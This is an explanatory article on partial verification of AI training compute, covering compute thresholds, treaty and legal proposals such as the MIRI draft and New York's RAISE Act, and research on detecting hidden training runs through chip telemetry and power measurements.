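# Partial verification of AI training: monitored and unmonitored computing side by side

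## What it means to monitor only part of AI computing

Partial verification of AI training means letting an outside party check what some of the world's AI chips are doing while others run unchecked. So far it is mostly a proposal. AI chips are specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and the companies that build the most capable AI models run tens of thousands of them at once. Governments and researchers who want to limit or oversee such models have therefore proposed monitoring the chips. Nobody can monitor every processor, so any workable scheme has gaps, and people disagree about which gaps are tolerable.

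### Training, post-training and inference

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets these weights in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

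Training Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion weights, would have taken one Nvidia H100 chip roughly 3,000 years. Meta used 16,384 of them, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Groups of chips each process a different share of the text, and they must pool their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model of that size, at two bytes per number, one full set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes. Because the chips repeat this exchange at every step, developers usually put them close together on a very fast network.

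Inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests, needs much less from the network than training does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, contrasts training inside one closed system with inference on separate copies of the model, each of which can run on different hardware. Each copy takes in a prompt and returns an answer without needing to exchange data with the others, so operators can spread the work over smaller sites in many regions. Over the life of a popular model, however, inference can use far more computing power than training did.

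Post-training falls between the two. It further trains a model that has finished its main training ("pre-training"), often by reinforcement learning. Copies of the model running on one group of chips attempt tasks such as programming problems, and a scoring program grades the attempts. A second group of chips uses the graded attempts to update the weights, then sends the new weights back to the copies. Producing the attempts is essentially inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the two groups do not run in lockstep, and the pace of training depends partly on how fast completed attempts arrive. The groups can exchange text and weights much less often than chips exchange data in pre-training.

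The computing power used for post-training varies widely. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports figures for a mid-sized open model that put post-training below 1% of the total. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20%. Older legal writing often counted only the final pre-training run, a practice that is getting harder to defend.

### Counting operations

"Compute" here means the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. An H100 chip peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and analysts often measure a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents".

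To estimate the compute in a training run, one multiplies four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

*Neurograf v1* (2026) is a family of five small Romanian-language models. Its developers used four H100s, with a combined peak of 3.96×10^15 FLOP/s, for 59.2 days, or about 5.1 million seconds. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 2×10^22 operations in that time. The developers report 9.06×10^21, so the chips averaged about 45% of peak. Training Llama 3.1 405B took around 3.8×10^25 FLOP, more than 4,000 times as much.

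The share of peak speed that chips reach is hard to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for language models. The Beam developers reached 21% when training ran steadily, and 18% when they included the slow periods after restarts. Someone who knows only how many chips a company had, and for how long, could therefore misjudge the size of a run by a factor of three. The peak also varies, because a chip can run about twice as fast when it works with less precise numbers.

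A second way to estimate training computation starts from the model. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the total is about six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, but the second requires details of the model and its data that companies tend to keep secret.

### What a verifier has to establish

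*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the US policy institute RAND, defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. It divides the task into two subgoals: confirming that the declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses.

Each subgoal covers two ways of breaking the rules. For declared computing, a company might lie about what it ran, or truthfully describe a forbidden run and hope nobody notices. For undeclared computing, it might run extra jobs on chips the inspectors know about, or run them in a data centre the inspectors have never heard of. Repeating a sample of a declared job addresses lies about what was run, but it does nothing to reveal an unknown data centre, so somebody has to look for buildings and chips.

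Baker and colleagues argue that a monitoring regime is roughly as good as its weakest check, because a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of being caught. Excellent inspection of declared sites is worth little if an equally large cluster goes unmonitored elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also say that several small violations, each too minor to notice, might together amount to a large one.

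Whether partial monitoring is enough depends on what the verifier wants to claim. It can support a claim about one place, such as "This cluster ran these jobs." To claim that nobody anywhere has trained a model above a certain size, the verifier also needs some reason to believe that the unmonitored chips could not have done it. Much of the disagreement over partial monitoring comes from people wanting the second kind of claim from arrangements that can support only the first.

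Baker and colleagues aim to cover only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They count chips spread over many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. They argue that checks below that scale would have to be more precise and would intrude on smaller data centres and even on consumer hardware.

### Why chips

Verifiers can track chips because they are physical objects, and a large training run needs so many that it becomes an industrial project costing billions of dollars. A verifier could in principle track electricity, data, algorithms or people instead, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no space and can be copied by anyone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, gives five reasons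 for tracking compute: it is necessary for advanced AI, large amounts of it are detectable, governments can deny people access to it, it can be counted, and few firms control it.

The last of these makes tracking new chips look feasible. According to the brief, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of enforcement measures by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), notes that ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also essentially controls CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processor and memory, according to *AI Chip Components*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI.

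AI chips are easier to count at some of these bottlenecks than at others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Most advanced processors go into phones and other products, so an inspector at the packaging stage would have far less sorting to do than one who counted silicon wafers. Epoch AI does not track Chinese designers such as Huawei and Cambricon separately, so these figures don't measure their output.

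The concentration of chip manufacturing also helps only with future chips. Inspectors at the factory cannot find the millions already in use.

Counting chips is a proxy for what the resulting models can do, which is people's real concern. Algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models, and some specialised models, for instance in biology, need little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a compute threshold (an amount above which rules apply) as a first filter that prompts a closer look.

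### Four ways to be partial

A regime can leave things out along four lines, and most proposals combine several.

- By actor. The rules bind some states, companies or customers and not others. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report on foreign customers who train large models, with no equivalent duty for domestic ones. President Trump later revoked the order behind the proposal.
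- By size of run or site. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and adds duties for its developer, once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. EngGPT2, trained on up to 512 GPUs with 5.7×10^22 FLOP in total, falls far below the line, as its developers note.
- By use. Rules might stop training and leave inference alone, or cover civilian work and exempt military clusters. They might also single out a field: the revoked US order set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.
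- By place. Inspectors may have access to some countries or sites only. About 75% of data centres lie outside Europe, so an EU regulator who wanted usage records from them would need help from other governments, or would have to enforce EU law abroad.

It is easy to confuse monitoring a company with monitoring the places where its computing happens. A company that has accepted monitoring at home can still rent chips in a country that has not, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this as a way around controls based on the location of hardware.

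### Exempt, outside and hidden compute

The chips that escape monitoring do so for three different reasons, and what would fix one case is useless in another.

Exempt compute consists of chips that the rules deliberately leave unmonitored. The four H100s behind Neurograf v1 would be exempt under every threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from existing proposals. The strictest of those, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would start monitoring at 16 H100s or 10^22 FLOP, and the whole Romanian project stayed just under that FLOP limit. The owner of exempt chips has broken no rule, so there is no violation to detect. If these chips turn out to matter, the rule would have to change, and many more people would be inspected.

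Outside compute belongs to states or companies that never joined the agreement, such as a large data centre in a non-member country. Even if members know where it is, its owner may use it freely or rent it to companies from member countries. Members can try to bring the country in, refuse to sell it chips, or forbid their own companies to rent there. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips, which seems few for such an obvious problem.

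Hidden compute consists of chips that the rules require an owner to declare but the owner conceals. No international agreement yet obliges anyone to declare AI chips, but a state could sign a future agreement, declare most of its data centres, and conceal one. The remedy is to detect hidden chips through satellite images, power records, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and to track new chips so that the concealed stock cannot grow. If such searches fail, Koopmanschap and Barten write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show."

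Chips can change category. If a state withdraws from an agreement, its monitored chips immediately become outside compute. An owner who splits a large cluster into many small ones may be trying to pass off hidden compute as exempt.

### Where the views divide

There are four broad views on how much AI computing a regime must monitor. Some people would monitor only the largest training runs, because they think the gravest risks start there. Others would monitor nearly every AI chip, since dangerous training may soon need less compute. A third group would stop training but let inference continue, which would keep existing services running. The fourth group, whose targets are the narrowest, would monitor exported chips and foreign customers and ask little of the exporting country's own companies.

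Supporters of partial monitoring disagree on five questions: whether inspectors can tell what a declared data centre has done, whether work can pass between monitored and unmonitored computers, how much computing power could stay hidden, how much unmonitored power is too much, and who would accept monitoring that others escape.

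## The case for monitoring only the largest training runs

Some people propose that inspectors monitor only the largest training runs. They expect a new and dangerous ability to appear first in a model trained with more compute than any before it. Such a run needs a large site that uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, and few organisations can pay for one. If the compute threshold for monitoring is high enough, university departments, small firms and owners of gaming computers never have to deal with an inspector.

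### Why the largest runs

Language models have sometimes gained abilities suddenly as their training grew. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Early models in its development scored close to zero on arithmetic until scores jumped at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. That may be true, but an almost correct answer is useless for many tasks, so the jump still matters to anyone dealing with the model. If developers can't predict what a larger model will do, outsiders gain the most from monitoring the largest one.

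One objection to monitoring only the largest training runs is that the compute needed for a given ability falls over time, so smaller developers will eventually match today's best models. Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the developers with the most compute will stay ahead because they benefit from the same improvements, and that they can use their stronger models to build defences against whatever the weaker ones make possible. If they are right, a regime has to keep up with the frontier but can let older levels of ability spread.

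The case for monitoring only the largest training runs is less convincing where attack is much easier than defence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. Monitoring only the largest runs would not have covered MegaSyn. Supporters of this approach would leave such tools to other laws, which is reasonable if those laws exist.

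The right threshold depends partly on what inspectors can measure. Baker and colleagues, who limit their analysis to uses of thousands of high-end chips over months, point out that verification often relies on random samples and approximate readings, so inspectors could not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. In their example, inspectors might confirm that 90% of a large model's training data complied with a rule, but a violation in the remaining 10% might involve too little compute to notice.

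The scope that Baker and colleagues chose begins near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4×10^14 operations per second, so five thousand of them would reach that threshold in 58 days. They would take about 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in New York's law. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might in practice set a much higher threshold, perhaps at hundreds of thousands of chips, because leading developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025.

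A lower threshold quickly brings in more developers, and regulators would have to read all their reports. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the paper was written. Baker and colleagues also see a high threshold as a limit on government overreach, though they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

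### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend a compute threshold as an "initial filter", while accepting that a large run isn't necessarily dangerous. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it is at least partly trained. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer who cuts it to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model. Because compute costs money, the developers above the threshold are also those best able to pay for compliance.

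Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold to identify models that might cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend enough on understanding them. The safeguards a model needs would then depend on tests of the finished model. Regulators might require some precautions as soon as a run crosses the threshold, but they should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

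Using the threshold only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, makes one kind of error less serious. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork and tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, no later test will correct the mistake. Their proposal therefore addresses the objection that the threshold catches too much, but not the objection that it catches too little.

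Their advice on what to count has held up less well. They would count only pre-training, because later training usually added about 1% to the total compute. The most it added in any case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14%. But they acknowledged that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The EU's AI Act, which they opposed on this point, counts post-training too, and New York has since chosen to do the same.

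### An agreement to give warning

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay in the US national-security magazine War on the Rocks, outlines what a frontier-only agreement between the United States and China might involve.

1. Each country declares in advance any training run above an agreed number of operations on the chips that the agreement covers. A run of that size is forbidden unless the country has declared it and allows monitoring.
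2. National laws oblige AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, meaning records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
3. A technical secretariat under joint control receives narrowly specified records of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring.
4. If the evidence suggests a violation, the secretariat asks for managed access, an arms-control term for a visit on which the host may shield whatever is irrelevant to the inspection.
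5. The two governments have agreed beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

Under this agreement, either country may train as large a model as it likes, provided it tells the other. Daley therefore calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", but thinks it useful because it makes surprises less damaging.

An agreement that only requires countries to give warning of large runs also needs less proof of compliance than a cap does. A country that accepts a cap gives up models it could have built, so it falls behind if a rival cheats undetected. If the agreement only requires warning, an undetected run still surprises the honest country, but that could have happened without any agreement. The honest country has lost some secrecy but hasn't slowed its own work. Governments also have less reason to conceal a run that they are free to carry out openly.

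Daley assumes, without arguing for it, that both countries want warning. The assumption is plausible if each expects development to continue, neither believes that a short lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the country in front has little reason to take part, and the agreement would appeal mainly to the country behind.

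The secretariat also has to discover a run in time. Daley notes that finding it after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Larger clusters leave less time to act. At the speed assumed above, 25,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but 100,000 would need only 29 days, so an inspector who spends a month negotiating a visit could arrive after the run has finished. Daley therefore asks for checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps, starting with closer inspection.

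Even a prompt and honest declaration doesn't cover every gain in ability, because reasoning models can improve by using more compute at inference, without a new training run. A developer might also divide a run among companies or countries, and the access needed to check for this could expose commercial and military secrets. Daley presents the two-country agreement as a simplification. Other states host chips and cloud services, so a real agreement would need their cooperation.

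### Matching public models to verified runs

Records from declared sites might also give inspectors some evidence about sites they have never seen. Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed technology in which a secure processor beside each AI chip can prove certain facts about what the chip has run. If a company installed it only in the data centres where it trains its largest models, inspectors could confirm that the company had done no significant unrecorded work there, but they would still know nothing about other buildings.

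Aarne and Petrie add a check on published models. Observers try to match each powerful, publicly available model to the verified run that produced it. If every model has a match, none came from an unverified run. A company that had secretly spent a fortune on training would normally want to sell the result, so a large secret run is less likely if no unmatched model appears.

The matching needs care because most users reach a model over the internet and can't see its weights. The strongest method is to run the public service on chips with the same secure processors. Otherwise, users can compare the model's answers and performance with those of a verified copy, which gives weaker evidence.

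The value of the check depends on how likely the owner of a secret model is to publish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer begins with a 10% suspicion that a company has carried out a secret run, and that such a company would publish the resulting model nine times out of ten. If the observer then finds a verified run behind every public model, the suspicion should fall to about 1%. If the owner would publish only one time in ten, it should fall only to about 9%. The check therefore works much better on a business that depends on selling access than on an intelligence agency.

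Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some developers may train models only for internal use. They expect this to become less common if the best models keep getting more expensive, because companies will be reluctant to spend so much on something they can't release. That seems too optimistic about companies that could use a model to speed up their own research, and it does not apply to governments, which don't need to earn the money back. New York's law already requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

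The check could be a useful part of a frontier-only regime. It cannot replace a search for hidden data centres, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that suspicion about such sites could keep governments racing each other in secret.

### What cloud providers can see

Many AI developers rent their chips, so the company that owns the chips may notice a large run before any government does. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that these compute providers keep records of heavy use, verify their customers' identities and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. They compared the role to that of banks, which already keep records and check identities to prevent money laundering.

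A provider doesn't have to read a customer's code or data to do this. Its billing records show how many chips the customer used and for how long, and it can usually see basic technical data about how the chips were working. Heim and colleagues thought this information would probably be enough to establish what type of job a customer ran and how much compute it used. It would not reveal what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. They hoped customers might eventually prove such details through confidential computing, which protects a job from the provider while the hardware produces evidence of what it ran.

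Bills alone give only a rough estimate of how much computation a customer used. At 40% of peak speed, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million H100-hours. But a customer who bought 60 million hours could have used anywhere from 4×10^25 FLOP, at 20% of peak, to 1.3×10^26 FLOP, at 60%. To tell whether the customer had crossed the 10^26 threshold, the provider would need data on what share of peak speed the chips reached.

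In 2024, the idea that providers could recognise training was largely a forecast. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested it with nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The researchers took each reading once per second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

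Training is recognisable by its backward pass, which inference lacks. This step computes the corrections to the weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A program that learned to recognise the resulting patterns distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, missing about 1% of training jobs and wrongly flagging about 3% of other jobs.

At a 3% error rate, a large cloud company would get about 300 false alarms from 10,000 ordinary jobs, which would be a nuisance. A rule that covered only frontier training runs would help, because the company could ignore every customer who had rented fewer than several thousand chips and investigate the few that remained.

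Results were worse when Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training. They devised 20 kinds of disguise and tested the program on each after training it on the other 19. The program averaged 92%, but scored below 90% on five of them and about 43% on the hardest. The experiments used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, so they do not show how well the method would work on a cluster of 50,000 chips.

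The readings are also reliable only if whoever controls them is honest. A customer who rents chips has no control over the provider's underlying system, so the provider can take its own readings. A company that owns its data centres could switch the readings off or replace them with false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. The problem is central to a frontier-only regime because several of the largest AI developers are compute providers themselves. Heim and colleagues would put such companies under the same duties as everyone else, but each company would then be keeping records on itself.

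An inspector could avoid relying on a chip's own readings by measuring its electricity supply from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this approach in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use when the chip updated the model's weights.

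Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. They held out each one in turn and trained the program on the other three. In three of the four cases, the program caught at least 99% of the training hidden by the held-out disguise. In the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, and an extra rule that looked for the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer using one would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on schedule, which makes a very large run easier to notice by other means.

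These results came from a single chip and from models far smaller than those at the frontier. The sensor also requires physical access to the machine, and probably a continuous presence at the site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a different approach for cases where an inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. It uses the timing and memory behaviour of test computations as statistical signs that a chip is busy. Knowing that a chip is busy is less informative than knowing what type of job it is running, but this method doesn't depend on the manufacturer's counters.

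Cloud providers therefore seem useful for monitoring customers who rent very large clusters. They are much less useful where the developer owns the data centers. A customer may also move to a country whose providers have no monitoring duties, so Heim and colleagues regard adoption by many countries as essential.

### Threshold laws in Europe and the United States

Several governments have adopted rules based on the size of training runs, though these mostly concern reporting. In the EU, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The FLOP total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and the Commission can raise or lower the threshold. The provider counts the FLOP and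 evaluates the model itself, and none of these duties requires it to let an outsider repeat the count.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes full effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in some cases.

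Further duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must register, publish a safety framework and send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that, to count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also reports that California's law, SB 53, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

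The revenue test spares small firms, and the Act has an exception for academic research at accredited New York colleges. But the revenue test is hard to reconcile with the idea that danger increases with compute. A new company with rich investors and few customers could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the framework and quarterly summary requirements.

New York relies mainly on companies to report truthfully when it enforces the Act. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a copy of the governor's announcement, links these penalties to missing reports and false statements. Members of the public may also report suspected incidents, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Whether the Act applies depends first on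 the developer's own calculations, and National Law Review advises companies to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help New York State review companies' safety frameworks. The centre's role is to assist the regulator, and it does not oblige each developer to submit to an audit. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and combines requirements similar to California's with independent audits of safety compliance.

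Of these laws, only the one in Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit. Such an audit could show that a company had ignored its safety obligations. But to find a training run missing from the company's records, the auditor would need the kind of evidence that Daley's secretariat would collect, such as chip inventories and data centre logs.

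## The case for bringing nearly every AI chip under monitoring

Those who want nearly every AI chip monitored think a single sufficiently capable model could be catastrophic no matter who trained it, so monitoring has to cover every group of chips that could produce one. Supporters of monitoring only the largest runs expect the world to be able to cope by the time smaller developers catch up, but proponents of broader monitoring doubt this. Koopmanschap and Barten argue more generally that wherever there is enough computing capacity to break an agreement, it "must be under a control regime".

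The most detailed plan of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress, possibly for decades, towards AI smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues fear that building such AI with today's methods would lead to human extinction. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that governments are not yet willing to sign.

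### Why so few exceptions

Scher and colleagues argue that a pause has to reach every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring must cover old chips as well as new ones. In a version of the proposal presented at a 2026 conference, they say the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Tracking only new production would eventually cover most of the world's computing power, because new chips will soon outnumber existing ones. But if 100,000 chips were enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could watch 50 million others and still miss it. Voluntary registration would not solve the problem either, since some owners would refuse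 and each government would suspect the other of holding chips back.

The argument for monitoring nearly every chip is strongest for a disaster that needs to happen only once. For harms that grow with the number of capable models, such as fraud, a regime that covered 95% of chips would still do a lot of good. But the remaining 5% might be enough to build superintelligence, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

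### The limits in the draft

The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones need no approval. The limit is slightly below the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the limit. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

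To get approval, the developer must show its training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts. The article requires this approval for the middle band, although the commentary on it describes the band as needing "reporting but not approval". EngGPT2, trained with 5.7×10^22 FLOP, would have needed written agreement from both countries' inspectors.

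Post-training has its own, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many had published the weights. The coalition could not stop people from running their copies, but it could forbid them from improving the models much. The limit would matter most for reasoning models. If post-training made up about 20% of the roughly 4×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, it took about 8×10^23 FLOP, eight times what the draft permits.

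To enforce these limits, the draft also requires any set of AI chips with a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Chips belong to the same set if they share a location, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a job. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold if they were in one building.

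Owners would keep their chips. Inspectors would visit large data centres, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger monitored building and use it remotely. Each government would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate its clusters, and would then update the list every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing something forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off.

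The draft also restricts research. Better algorithms or better chips would let a small cluster do what now takes a large one, so the coalition would ban or supervise work on both. Without these restrictions, the hardware limits would soon become ineffective.

### States that do not join

The draft is meant to eliminate outside compute. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Customers in non-member countries could still rent computing power from member countries, since inspectors would be monitoring those chips, but the coalition could end these rentals. Scher and colleagues hope access to hardware will persuade countries to join.

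The embargo depends heavily on TSMC, which is based in Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard to include in a treaty led by China and the United States. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

An embargo does not affect chips that a non-member already has. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Sanctions and diplomacy should come first unless time is short. Members would agree not to retaliate, but a non-member would have made no such agreement.

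Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive attacks. Many governments would dispute that reading. The draft also treats a member that leaves much like a state that never joined. A member must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

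### A start that passes through partial monitoring

Nearly complete coverage is the plan's final stage. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to it that begins with only the United States and China.

1. The two governments make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They confidentially tell each other once a year about their most consequential AI systems and where their data centres are. They also give notice of major training runs above an agreed size.
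3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

Two later stages cover the research needed before anyone could build superintelligence safely. The second stage closely resembles Daley's proposed warning agreement, so people who want complete coverage and people who want only notice of large runs could support the same first steps, though they would disagree about whether to stop there.

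Once the treaty is in force, its coverage would again grow in steps, this time by cluster size. The times below assume that the chips run at half their peak speed with less precise, 8-bit numbers.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
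| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | Year 2 |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines fall just before a cluster could complete a forbidden run. This is a sensible way to decide whom to inspect first, and it would cover most AI chips quickly because most are in a few large facilities. But the deadlines are early enough only if the run starts when the treaty does and uses a single cluster. An owner who began earlier, or combined several small clusters, might finish before the inspectors arrived.

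The appendix's schedule is also hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which allows 120 days for every covered cluster, including those with fewer than 100 chips. Two years seems more realistic. Scher and colleagues recognise that a slow start would give states more opportunity to hide chips. They compare it to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect.

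### Why the proposed limits differ by up to a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they examined. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The table's conversions to H100s assume 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

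| Limit | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Post-training forbidden above | – | 10^23 FLOP | – | – |
| Computing speed forbidden above | – | – | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
| Training needs a licence or monitoring above | – | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
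| Post-training needs a licence | – | – | If it makes the model more capable | – |
| Computing speed needs a licence or monitoring above | – | 16 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The proposed thresholds for a ban range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Much of the difference seems to come from where each proposal would stop AI relative to the current frontier. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a ban at 10^27 would have allowed a run twice that size if regulators licensed it. Scher and colleagues want new models to stay well behind the best existing ones. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

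The proposals may also differ in how much algorithmic progress they allow for. MIRI expects that an agreement could not take effect for one or two years, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, algorithmic progress would make up a thousandfold difference in compute in a little over six years. Someone who expects a limit to last for decades, or doubts that a research ban would work, has good reason to start with a low limit.

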